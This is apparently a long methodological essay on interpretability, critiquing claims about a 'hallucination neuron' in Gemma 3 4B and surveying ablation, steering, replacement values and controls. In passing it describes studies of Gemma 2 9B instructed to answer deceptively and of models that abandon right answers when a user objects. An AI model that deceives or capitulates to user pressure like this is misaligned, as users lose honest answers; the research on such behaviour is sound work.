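In this sum over the training examples, x is the neuron's value, y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and p is the probability that the probe already assigns to a wrong answer. So y − p is the probe's remaining error, and a neuron gets a weight only if its value tracks that error closely enough.

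The arithmetic is easier in linear regression, where the same penalty applies. Suppose K and its near-copy M have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 with the label. We rescale all three to a standard deviation of 1 and average over examples instead of summing. With λ at 0.35, K gets a weight of 0.15. M's correlation with the remaining error is then 0.48 − 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.345, which is below 0.35, so M gets a weight of zero. K gets all the weight for any λ between 0.30 and 0.50. Even at 0.10, K's weight is 0.31 and M's is 0.11. With 400 examples, K's lead of 0.02 could easily be due to chance, and M might get the larger weight in another sample.

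Units matter even for a neuron with no near-copies. If a neuron's values form two bell curves with the same standard deviation s, the best weight for it on its own, without a penalty, is

θ = (m₁ − m₀)/s² = d/s

Two neurons with a d of 0.5 separate the classes equally well, but if their standard deviations are 0.010 and 0.002, their weights are 50 and 250. Researchers can remove this effect by dividing each neuron's values by their standard deviation before fitting the probe, but Gao and colleagues don't describe doing this.

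This could explain all of 4288's lead. *Neuron 4288*, Nguyen's page on the six tests, gives d as 0.326 for 4288 and 0.477 for a "runner-up", which is probably neuron 8547, the second by weight. If weights were proportional to d/s, 4288's standard deviation would have to be about two-fifths of the runner-up's for its weight to be 1.65 times as large. The page doesn't give the standard deviations, but they would be easy to compute from the stored data.

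A small standard deviation also delays a neuron's selection. Before the probe has selected any neurons, p is 0.5 for every answer. With 1,000 examples per class, the sum in the condition above is then 500 times the gap between the class means, so a neuron can get a weight only if

m₁ − m₀ > 0.002/C

A neuron can enter the probe only if its gap exceeds 0.0067 at C = 0.3, or 0.002 at C = 1.0. A neuron with a d of 0.326 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a gap of 0.0033, so it would be absent at 0.3 but could enter at 1.0. Its weight could then grow quickly because its values vary so little. Other neurons in the probe would change these figures, but the pattern matches what Nguyen found when varying the penalty.

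### What the six tests measured

The table lists the results from *Neuron 4288*. The page mentions an AUC threshold but doesn't give its value, so the AUC comparison is with the best single neuron.

| Test | Result for 4288 | Cutoff or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on its own | 0.590 | Best single neuron: 0.703 |
| Cohen's d | 0.326 | 0.5 |
| Selected at nine values of C | 3 of 9 | No number given |
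| Largest contributor to the probe's score | 7.4% of examples | 30% |
| Accuracy lost when zeroed | 1.03 points | 2 points |
| Highest correlation with another neuron | 0.492 | No number given |

The first two tests count as one, because neuron 4288's AUC of 0.590 is what its d predicts. The AUC test is useful for comparing 4288 with other neurons. Neuron 833 in layer 13 had an AUC of 0.703, and neuron 8547 also did better than 4288. If activations are normally distributed, the best threshold classifies about 56% of answers correctly at an AUC of 0.590, compared with 65% at 0.703. If Nguyen used the 780 test answers, the difference between the two AUCs is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to sampling error. Neuron 4288 therefore fails the ranking half of claim 3, whether Nguyen compared it with all 348,160 neurons or only with the 38.

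It is also unclear which sample d was computed from. If it was the test set, with 390 answers per class, the 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.47. If it was the training set, with 1,000 per class, the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.41, but the estimate is probably too high, because the neuron was selected using a probe trained on those same answers. Both intervals lie above zero and below the 0.5 cutoff, so neuron 4288 does separate the classes a little, as claim 1 requires, but it misses the cutoff by more than sampling error.

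The runner-up's d of 0.477 also misses the cutoff, but its interval for 390 per class runs from 0.33 to 0.62, so the true value could be on either side. The gap between the runner-up and 4288 does not clearly exceed sampling error. Neuron 833 would probably have passed, since its AUC of 0.703 corresponds to a d of about 0.75. It still would not have been the centre of the detector, because a neuron that matched the detector's AUC of 0.843 by itself would need a d of about 1.42. Neuron 4288 therefore missed a cutoff that was already lenient for a claim that one neuron carries the whole signal.

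### Its share of the detector

Two of the tests measure how much neuron 4288 adds to the probe's score. On each example, Nguyen multiplied every neuron's value by its weight and noted which neuron contributed most. Neuron 4288 contributed most on 7.4% of examples, almost three times the 2.6% expected if all 38 neurons were equally likely to come first. That is still far below the 30% Nguyen required to call a feature dominant.

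This test could rank a neuron first on nearly all examples even if the neuron doesn't help distinguish them. CETT is never negative, so a neuron with a large, steady CETT and a positive weight adds a large amount to every score. Subtracting each neuron's average contribution before ranking would fix this.

In the other test, Nguyen set neuron 4288 to zero, and accuracy fell by 1.03 percentage points. The page calls this an ablation, but 1.03 points is 8 answers out of 780, the size of the probe's test set. Nguyen therefore almost certainly zeroed the neuron's value in the probe and did not change the model. If so, the test measures how much the probe relies on 4288 and has no bearing on claim 4.

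It is a rough test even of the detector. Removing a value that is never negative lowers every score, so some answers cross the threshold only because it is no longer in the right place. Refitting the probe without 4288 would correct this and let the other neurons' weights adjust, so the drop in accuracy would probably be smaller. The result also needs a confidence interval. If 14 classifications became wrong and 6 became right, for example, the 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 2.1 points, which includes the 2-point cutoff.

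The probe is 26.5 points better than guessing. An equal share of that among 38 neurons would be 0.7 points each, so 4288's loss of 1.03 points is a little above an equal share. If the neurons were independent, the squares of their Cohen's d values would add up to the square of the detector's d, and 4288 would supply about 5% of the total, twice an equal share. By these estimates, 4288 is a fairly useful member of a large group.

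On the same calculation, neuron 833 would supply about 28% of the total if it is one of the 38. In *A broader thesis, built from three anchors, inside one Gemma case study*, Nguyen concludes that the signal comes from a distributed detector, not a single node. But the failure of 4288 doesn't rule out a different dominant neuron, and Nguyen reports none of the other five tests for 833. Weakening the penalty gives better evidence for a distributed signal. Nguyen's overview, *Detection Is Not Enough*, reports that at C = 3.0, 219 neurons had positive weights and accuracy rose four points to 80.5%. Adding neurons would not have raised accuracy that much if only a few carried the signal.

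### Stability and stand-ins

Nguyen regards varying the penalty as the sharpest of the six tests. Neuron 4288 was absent from the probe when C was 0.3 or lower, then ranked first by weight at 1.0, fifth at 3.0 and eleventh at 10.0. At C = 0.3, the probe was already right 69.5% of the time without the neuron.

The score of 3 out of 9 makes the neuron seem more erratic than it was. It was present at all three values of C from 1.0 upwards and absent at the six lower ones, so a grid with more weak penalties would have produced a higher score. Fifth place among 219 neurons is also near the top. But the test does show that which neuron ranks first depends on a setting the researcher chooses. If Nguyen had used C = 3.0, a different neuron would have ranked first and probably had its own page.

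Nguyen attributes this instability to correlated neurons, and *Week 2* calls 4288 a "correlated bystander". Differences in the neurons' standard deviations would produce the same pattern. As C rises, neurons with ever smaller standard deviations can enter the probe, some with very large weights, and neurons that ranked high at lower C fall in the ranking. Consistent with this, *Week 2* reports that different neurons had extreme weights at each C. Refitting the probe on rescaled values would show which explanation is right.

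The correlation test only weakly supports Nguyen's account. The highest correlation Nguyen found between neuron 4288 and another neuron was 0.492, with neuron 1359 in layer 26, which had a weight of zero. Nguyen treats this as the pattern to expect when an L1 penalty selects one neuron from a correlated group. But a correlation of 0.492 means the two neurons share only about 24% of their variance, so 1359's value on an answer is a poor guide to 4288's. On its own, this result makes 4288 look fairly distinctive.

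Several neurons that are each weakly correlated with neuron 4288 could still replace it together. If 4288 belonged to a group in which every pair had a correlation of 0.49, the average of ten others would have a correlation of 0.67 with it. A list of pairwise correlations cannot settle whether such a combination exists. Refitting the probe without 4288, at the same C, would settle it, and until someone does so, the second half of claim 3 remains open.

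*We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* differs from the test results on two points. Nguyen writes that neuron 4288 vanishes when the penalty loosens, but it was absent under strong penalties and present under weak ones. Nguyen also writes that the neuron failed "multiple causal tests", but if the zeroing took place in the probe, none of the six tests was a causal test of the model.

### When Nguyen fixed the cutoffs

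Neither *Neuron 4288* nor Nguyen's other pages include a dated record showing that the cutoffs were set before the results. The timeline in *Week 2* dates the verdict on all six tests to 16 March and has no earlier entry for the cutoffs. *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* describes the tests as fixed diagnostics from a "committed" investigation, which in software usually means that the files were saved in a version history. That history could show that the cutoffs came first, but the pages don't point to an entry that does. The cutoff for d is therefore not pre-registered, and the only evidence that it was pre-specified is Nguyen's statement.

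It makes little difference when the cutoff for d was set. With 390 answers per class, any cutoff above 0.47 gives the same result, and the claim that the detector depends mainly on one neuron implies a much higher cutoff. Timing matters more for the correlation, which had no cutoff. Nguyen counted a highest correlation of 0.492 against the neuron, but a researcher defending it could have cited the same figure as evidence that it has no near-copy. A stated cutoff would have ruled out one of these readings.

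All of this comes from one person's project pages about one model. The code repository, also titled *Detection Is Not Enough*, began as a copy of the code that Gao and colleagues' group released. That helps make the replication faithful, but any mistake in the shared code could affect both sets of results. Nguyen publishes negative findings, including corrections to the project's earlier claims, which gives some reason for confidence.

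### A five-step check on the same model

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues tested the whole list of selected hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B, instead of the one with the largest weight. They also changed the labelling, using a simple program that compared each response with the known answer and counted any refusal as wrong. On trivia questions, with C again at 1.0, their probe kept only 9 neurons and had an AUC of 0.811. Nguyen had found 38, and Gao and colleagues about 35. Similar methods therefore selected very different numbers of neurons in the same model.

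In their first three steps, they examined the list for one set of questions. For each step, the table gives the result that would raise a concern, then the result they found. For trivia, they used a second run, which selected 10 neurons.

| Step | Concern if | Trivia | Biomedical | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | Above about 30% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
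| Average overlap between lists from resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The overlap in the second row is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. For two lists of ten, a value of 0.47 means they share about six neurons. The biomedical value of 0.69 is only 0.01 below the threshold, so that list would count as stable if the threshold were slightly lower. Since the thresholds are only guidelines, results this close to a threshold deserve little weight. The L2 results are too far below 50% for a small change in the threshold to matter.

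Each selected neuron's highest correlation was between 0.613 and 0.973. Neuron 4288's correlation of 0.492 is below that range, so it would raise no concern by this standard, although Nguyen counted it as a failure. The comparison is approximate because the two searches may have used different samples and features.

We can't conclude much from these correlations without knowing how often a randomly chosen neuron has a partner with a correlation above 0.7. All the neurons in a layer share the same denominator in CETT, so their values tend to rise together when the layer's total output shrinks. Perhaps most neurons in the model have such a partner. The selected neurons would still have close substitutes, but this would reflect the measure and the model in general and have no special connection to hallucination.

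The first and third steps are also related. A neuron with many near-copies tends to drop down the L2 ranking because the L2 penalty spreads its weight across them, so the high correlations partly explain the low overlap between the L1 and L2 lists. Differences in standard deviation could also lower the overlap, because both penalties depend on the units in which activations are measured. Resampling the data is the most direct check of the three, since it repeats the selection. Nobody has reported doing this for neuron 4288.

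The fifth step compares the neuron lists from different sets of questions. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, the trivia and web lists shared one, and the biomedical and web lists shared none. Cavus and colleagues calculate that two lists drawn at random from all 348,160 neurons would almost never share four. This is a very weak test, because any method that favours neurons with large or variable values will repeatedly select some of the same ones, whether or not they have anything to do with hallucination.

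A probe trained on web questions had an AUC of 0.809 on biomedical questions, even though the web and biomedical lists had no neuron in common. Different neurons can therefore carry much of the same information. This result is stronger evidence than any pairwise correlation that neurons can stand in for one another, because it measures how well the alternatives classify answers.

The fourth step was to intervene on the model by setting the selected neurons to zero. This lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%, so the selected neurons made a difference of one further point, or about 5 answers in 500. Cavus and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but their test compared the model with the selected neurons at zero to the unmodified model. It doesn't show that the selected neurons matter more than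 random ones.

The direction of the effect also counts against the name "hallucination neuron". If these neurons produced false answers, suppressing them should have made the model more accurate, but accuracy fell. Refusals counted as wrong, so some of the drop may have come from the model declining to answer more often, which would fit Gao and colleagues' idea of over-compliance. But doubling the activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%. MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions fell in both cases too, from 48.6% to 47.7% with the neurons at zero and to 46.7% with their activations doubled. We would expect mild general disruption to cause small losses in both directions. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the model's other abilities suffered, and they call that test the most important follow-up.

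Cavus and colleagues name three neurons that appeared on more than one list, and 4288 is not among them. Their strongest candidate, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was on Gemma's trivia and biomedical lists and on MedGemma's biomedical list. A neuron that recurs across models and questions is a better candidate for study than one with a large weight in a single fit, though it may still only stand in for a group of correlated neurons. They suggest ablating 4146 alone as a next step but did not do so.

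## Testing whether the model uses the unit

Measuring neuron 4146 on more questions can't show whether Gemma 3 4B uses it, because activations alone don't contain the answer. Suppose each extra unit of a neuron's activation raises the log-odds of a wrong answer by b. The size of b depends on the neuron's outgoing weights and on what later layers do with its output. The difference in activation between wrong and right answers then changes the log-odds by

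b(m₁ − m₀) = b × d × s

where m₁ and m₀ are the class means and s is the pooled standard deviation. Researchers can compute d and s from stored activations, but to learn b they have to change the neuron and run the rest of the model.

This is why a neuron with a large d can be unused and one with a small d can still matter. Zeroing a neuron removes its whole activation, of which the difference between the classes may be only a small part. In K's first version, the average activation is 1.1 on wrong answers and 1.0 on right ones, so zeroing K on an average wrong answer has eleven times the effect of removing only the 0.1 difference. Real networks aren't linear, but this arithmetic explains several results that otherwise seem to conflict.

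### Selective units and important units

Researchers argued in 2018 over whether separation predicts importance in image classifiers. Ari Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a class selectivity score,

selectivity = (m₁ − m₀) / (m₁ + m₀)

where m₁ is its mean activation on the class that activates it most and m₀ is its mean on all other classes. A unit that is active on only one class scores 1, and a unit that is equally active on all of them scores 0. Unlike Cohen's d, the score ignores the spread within each class. The on-off unit with a d of 0.47, for example, has a selectivity of 1.

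Morcos and colleagues then ablated units and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting loss of accuracy. A review by Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, reports that they found little relationship between the two. Most units had little effect on accuracy, and the units that did affect it were as likely to respond to a confusing mixture of classes as to one clear class.

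Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong outcome to measure. They used AlexNet, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they ablated a unit that was active on beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that was active on waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

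The overall figure hides this damage because it averages 365 classes. A 0.2-point fall in the average is a net loss of roughly 73 points across the classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those points.

For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some of that drop comes from picking out the worst class after seeing the results. With 200 test images per class, an ablation that changed one answer in twenty at random, with no net effect on accuracy, would still typically lower accuracy on the worst of 365 classes by nearly 5 points. Drops of 23 and 50 points are far too large to explain this way, and the affected classes match what the units respond to. For smaller drops, researchers should use half of the images to pick the class and the other half to measure the drop.

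Selectivity remained a poor guide to importance after the reply. Barrett and colleagues report that when researchers score each unit by the largest loss in any class, the correlation with selectivity is only about 0.22 in absolute value, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, while many others were unimportant. So a selective unit can have a specialised role, but researchers have to ablate it to find out.

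These experiments studied selectivity in networks that were already trained. In 2020 Leavitt and Morcos instead changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the objective that rewarded or penalised it. Penalising selectivity had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it, while rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy. Image classifiers can therefore do without much of the selectivity they normally develop.

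A similar, well-known case is the "sentiment neuron" in a language model. Researchers at OpenAI found it in 2017 in a network they had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The neuron could, by itself, sort reviews into positive and negative almost as well as the whole network, but little changed when other researchers ablated it.

### Similar separation, different effects

In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) scored ten neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Each neuron was highly active on one concept, such as fire or sailboats. The selectivity score converts Cohen's d, after Hedges' correction, into an AUC with the bell-curve formula Φ(d/√2). All ten scored 0.999 or 1.000, so every d was above 4.

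To measure causal effect, Bocini set each neuron's activation to zero, then to twice its original value, on images of its concept. Bocini then measured how far the model's final summary vector for the image moved, as a share of the vector's length. The average shift was about 9% for the mushroom neuron and 37% for the fashion-model neuron. A robustness score, which compares activations on clean and distorted images, ranged from 0.04 for the puppy neuron to 0.48 for the Arabic-alphabet neuron. Bocini also scored how often people recognised the concept in images that activated the neuron strongly, including images generated for that purpose. This score was 0.87 for fire and 0.20 for puppies.

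The ten neurons may have differed in separation more than these scores suggest, because an AUC can't exceed 1. A d of 5 and a d of 15 both give an AUC that rounds to 1.000, so reporting d would have been more informative. The causal test had no random neurons for comparison and used only images of the neuron's own concept, so it doesn't show that any effect was specific. The thesis reports a strong trade-off between causal effect and robustness (rank correlation −0.76), but the ten pairs of scores in its table give a rank correlation of about 0.02.

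Results for correctness in language models are less encouraging. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) tested 300 learned features that were often active and correlated with correctness. Ablating each feature separately had a negligible effect on accuracy and on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The paper also tested steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal state. Steering with the 128 features that had seemed most useful lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points.

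A probe can also rely on units that matter little to the model. Tiwari and colleagues, whose truth probe and model relied on largely different features, ablated features in Gemma 2 9B after instructing it to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false. Ablating 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's output changed 13% of the answers. Ablating 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating 16 random features changed 1%. But the probe-only features moved the probe's output about five times as much as the shared features did.

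A larger disturbance didn't cause the difference in behaviour. The 16 features closest to the probe's direction made up 13.9% of the length of the model's internal state, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, yet ablating them changed about half as many answers. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The three groups stayed in the same order, but the held-out figures better indicate the size of the difference.

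The direction of the changes shows why a feature's name needs to be tested separately. In one run, ablating features from a truth probe made a deceptive model more likely to answer "false", but not more truthful. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Ablating more features didn't always change more answers. The share of changed answers peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126, because some of the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

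### What to put in the unit's place

An intervention needs a replacement value, and which value to use depends on the claim being tested. The table shows four options for K's second version, which averages 2.0 on wrong answers and 1.0 on right ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class.

| Replacement | K's new average on wrong answers | What an effect would show |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The model depends on K's output in some way. |
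| Average over all answers | 1.5 | K's variation between answers matters. |
| Value from a right answer | 1.0 | The difference between wrong and right answers matters. |
| Twice its own value | 4.0 | A strong push on K can change the answer. |

Zero is four standard deviations below K's usual activation on wrong answers and two below its usual activation on right ones. Later layers have rarely received such a value from K, so zeroing it may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to hallucination.

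In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested Qwen3 0.6B, a small open model, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz picked the 12 neurons with the strongest effects when zeroed and measured the answer margin, which is the score the model gives the right option minus the score it gives the wrong one. Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons cut it by about 0%. On ten new questions, zeroing the original 12 cut the margin by 24%.

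When Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% or less, even though the results so far make these look like neurons for capital cities. The neurons' activations were almost the same on every question. They typically differed from a neuron's own average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model needed a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no evidence that the signal carried information about Paris or Stockholm. A small separation between questions and a large effect from zeroing would therefore both have been correct results.

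*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) identified 188 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose activations on English overlapped little with those on six other languages. Zeroing these neurons reduced the probability that the model gave to the correct next token of English text by only about 1% on average, but replacing their activations with averages from the other languages reduced it by a factor of more than four.

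Zero was a normal value for these neurons on English text, where their average activations were about half a standard deviation from zero and 70% of the averages were negative. Their averages on other languages were about 1.6 standard deviations from those on English, so zeroing changed their activations much less than switching languages did. A researcher who only zeroed the neurons would have concluded that they did nothing for English.

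In both studies, the effect was small when the replacement was close to the original value and large when it was far from it. For a claim about the difference between two classes, the most relevant replacement is a value from the other class. To test a hallucination neuron, a researcher would take a question the model answers wrongly, insert the neuron's activation from a similar question it answers correctly, and see whether the wrong answer becomes less likely. The questions should match in topic and answer length, or the inserted value may also reflect those differences.

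*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) shows how much the choice of value matters for knowledge and refusal. It studies two published features in Gemma 2 2B that separate people, films, songs and cities the model knows about from those it doesn't, with AUCs of 0.874 and 0.745. For normal distributions, an AUC of 0.874 corresponds to a d of 1.62, which is above even the demanding cutoff of 1.35 for K. Strong steering with the second feature raised the model's refusal rate on questions about unknown subjects from 33% to 79%.

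Those results came from activations far outside the feature's usual range. When Che and Li set the feature to a high but natural value, near its 95th percentile, the share of declined questions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to a value beyond any they had observed raised the share by 12 points.

They then swapped feature values between matched questions about known and unknown subjects. The model declined to answer questions about unknown subjects 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying a feature's value from an unknown subject to a known one reproduced 12% of that gap for the first feature and 5% for the second. Copying in the opposite direction removed 7% and 20% of the gap, respectively. All four intervals included zero.

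A null result like this could mean that the method can't detect anything. To check, Che and Li applied a natural value to a separate direction for refusing instructions, and refusals rose by 29 points. They also found that accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a subject's common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the model's whole internal state at the name recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The useful information was therefore present at that point in the model, but the feature didn't carry it.

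Researchers also need to check the sign of an intervention. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test that pushed a feature in the wrong direction. A nonlinear function turned the result into zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. The same mistake is easy to make with neurons found using CETT, which discards the sign of the activation. If a neuron's activation is −2, adding a positive amount makes its contribution smaller, while multiplying by 2 makes it larger.

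### Controls and outcomes

Intervening on random neurons shows how much the same kind of intervention disturbs the model in general. The random neurons should match the selected ones in layer and number, and the intervention should change their activations by about as much. The size of the change needs matching because replacing activations with values from another class changes the selected neurons more than most random ones, since they were selected for their separation between classes.

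*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* shifted the activations of random neurons by the same number of standard deviations as those of the language neurons. It measured damage as the increase in negative log-likelihood, which is zero if the probability of the correct next token doesn't change and 0.69 if it halves. Averaged over seven languages, the damage was 0.013 for the random neurons and 1.198 for the language neurons, so it depended on which neurons were changed.

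One random set is too few, because chance decides whether it contains an important neuron. As with shuffled labels, the number of random sets limits how low the p-value can go, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 sets. Nguyen's eight random sets of 38 neurons could not have given a p-value below 0.11. Yavuz drew only one random group per question, but the results were consistent across many questions.

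Having a larger effect than random neurons isn't enough, as the 12 neurons for capital questions showed. Another useful control is a unit that looked promising but failed an earlier test. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) concerns models that give up a right answer when a user objects. The researchers planned to ablate a direction that had failed validation as well as those that had passed, because an effect from the failed direction would suggest general disturbance. They also ran the modified and unmodified models through the same code, so that the intervention was the only difference. Neuron 4288 could serve as the failed unit in a test of neuron 4146.

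The test has to measure the function claimed for the neuron, as the dispute over image classifiers showed. For a hallucination neuron, a researcher should count wrong answers, right answers and refusals separately.

Detecting a small effect on answers takes many questions. Suppose zeroing K changes 5% of answers and lowers accuracy by a net 1 percentage point. Detecting this drop with 80% probability takes about 3,900 questions, while Cavus and colleagues used 500. The margin is a more sensitive measure because it can change on every question. But a 27% cut in the margin leaves the model's answer the same, so a change in the margin supports a weaker claim than a change in the answers.

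A test of specificity also needs a second behaviour that should stay the same. It should have a similar form of answer to the first and be about as difficult, since damage that has little effect on an easy task may cause a hard one to fail. For neuron 4146, the second behaviour might be answering short questions about a passage that contains the answer, with replies the same length as those to the trivia questions.

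A researcher needs an equivalence test to show that the second behaviour stayed the same, and should also compare the two effects directly. If ablation lowers one score by 3 points and the other by 2, the first change may be statistically significant and the second not, even though the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Finally, the model must still produce sensible output after ablation. Tiwari and colleagues checked that every answer was either "true" or "false". For longer answers, researchers can measure how well the modified model predicts ordinary text.

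### When the network compensates

The main objection to ablation is that a network may compensate for the ablated part. Yavuz cites earlier work that found backup attention heads, which take over when researchers ablate the usual ones. That work also found the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for an ablated layer. If K has such a backup, zeroing K may leave the answers unchanged even though the intact model was using K.

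Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave two reasons for not relying on ablation in *Many Are My Names*, their study of role-play in Gemma 3 4B. Several learned features may carry the same information, and the model may read that information at more than one token. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour already known to be linked to it.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, a unit's being sufficient for a behaviour does not establish whether it is necessary. In a two-unit version of one construction, a behaviour appears whenever a score is positive. The score starts at −1, and each active unit adds 1.5. With both units active the score is 2, and removing either one leaves 0.5, so neither is necessary. On an input where neither is active, switching on either one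 raises the score to 0.5, so each is sufficient.

This example also shows why researchers should record margins. Removing one unit lowers the score by 1.5, which reveals the unit's contribution even though the behaviour doesn't change. But if a backup becomes active only after the removal, it can restore the score too. In that case, ablating K and its likely backup together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

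In a second study, Yavuz searched directly for alternative sets of neurons. The study followed a demonstration by Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3 32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested three small models on two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, in this case "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

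The replacement made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here Simba, on 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question. Replacing random neurons never did. Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the twelve neurons. The smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference alone.

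Such alternatives were more common when the model's original margin was small. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of 13 with a larger margin, though Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results. A small margin is easy to overturn, so many subsets can do it. Values from unrelated two-step questions also lowered the margin, so part of the effect was general disruption. These results are strong evidence against calling any one of the 12 neurons indispensable, but they don't show that the intact model used each subset separately.

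Danilov and colleagues got around compensation by steering, because a backup can't mask an effect that comes from adding a signal. They pushed each feature in both directions and looked for consistent changes in the text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, draws the usual distinction between ablation, which provides evidence of necessity on the inputs tested, and steering, which provides evidence of sufficiency in a given context.

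Steering has the opposite weakness of finding effects too easily. Danilov and colleagues also steered with 50 random directions in each of three layers, and between 40% and 72% of them passed the same consistency test as the real features. The random directions' effects were mostly incoherent. Some real features made a role-play character admit to being an AI, but no random direction did. A consistent change in the output therefore isn't enough evidence, so researchers need to compare the particular change with those that random directions produce.

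Steering also usually pushes a feature beyond its natural values. Che and Li argue that this shows only that someone can control the behaviour through the feature. Showing that the feature is sufficient requires reproducing the behaviour with its natural value. They tested a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates known from unknown subjects. Inserting its natural value for an unknown subject reproduced 89% of the difference in declined questions, but removing that value eliminated only 7%. The model may have backups for this direction, or it may rarely rely on the direction even though the direction can trigger the behaviour.

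To help decide between such explanations, Che and Li used a test they call downstream rescue. They first changed the model at an earlier layer so that it declined fewer questions about unknown subjects. Then they restored only the direction's original value at the later layer. In Llama, 26% of the behaviour returned. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction, but either most of the earlier change's effect went through other routes or later layers compensated.

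Rescue worked much better for a set of 147 learned features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M, a very small model. Inserting the features' natural values reproduced 95% of the normal difference between singular and plural verbs, removing them eliminated 95%, and restoring them after an earlier change recovered 88%. The tests can therefore give a clear positive result, although this one was for a large set of features.

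The model may use K even if ablating K has no effect, because another neuron may take over when K is gone. But such compensation would make K replaceable, so it can't support the claim that K is special. If researchers find no effect both after ablating K together with its near-copies and after inserting natural values, compensation is a guess that needs its own evidence.

### Double dissociation

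Suppose ablating K makes a model worse at trivia but leaves its grammar intact. K may have a specialised role in recalling facts, or trivia may be the more fragile ability, so that almost any damage would affect it first. A similar question remains about the French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues ablated, since French may be more fragile than English in a model trained mostly on English.

Neuropsychologists faced this problem with brain injuries, and in 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber described a solution called double dissociation. One injury harms one ability and spares another, while a different injury does the reverse. A difference in how fragile the two abilities are can't easily explain both results.

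In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) applied the test to analogies in Qwen3.8 27B. The model read a short text and named its subject and the general pattern it described, such as a tipping point. One text described an ecosystem that collapses once stress passes a critical level. The unmodified model identified the pattern as a critical transition and the subject as ecosystem resilience.

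Nordfors then zeroed the neurons for tipping points throughout the model. The model now named the pattern as the Dunning-Kruger effect but still gave an ecological subject. When Nordfors zeroed the ecology neurons instead, the model still named a critical phenomenon but gave the subject as biophysics. Zeroing at least as many random neurons in every layer changed neither answer. Nordfors found the same double dissociation with a text about a deadlocked legislature, using the same neurons for tipping points and a different set for politics.

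The evidence is suggestive, but more limited than the number of examples implies. Nordfors shows twelve more texts, but only with the pattern's neurons zeroed, so they are single dissociations. Nordfors also chose which texts to show after running the test on all of them, and gives no success rates. Zeroing the pattern's neurons removed the pattern on most texts, but left the subject intact less often. Even in the ecosystem example, the modified model called the subject "Ecological Nonsense" and described the text as using invented terms, which suggests some general damage.

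The result also provides little evidence about single neurons. Each set held 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model, and most of them contributed to several patterns and subjects. Nordfors concludes that the sets as wholes separate patterns from subjects, so a neuron in the tipping-point set may have no specialised role of its own.

The language neurons are a better-measured case. The researchers replaced the activations of each language's neurons in turn and measured the damage to all seven languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average damage was 1.198 to the neurons' own language and 0.006 to the others. Chinese was the only exception to this pattern, because replacing the 27 neurons assigned only to Chinese did almost no damage. Replacing a group of 232 neurons assigned to Chinese and Japanese together damaged both languages, so the group's function applied to both.

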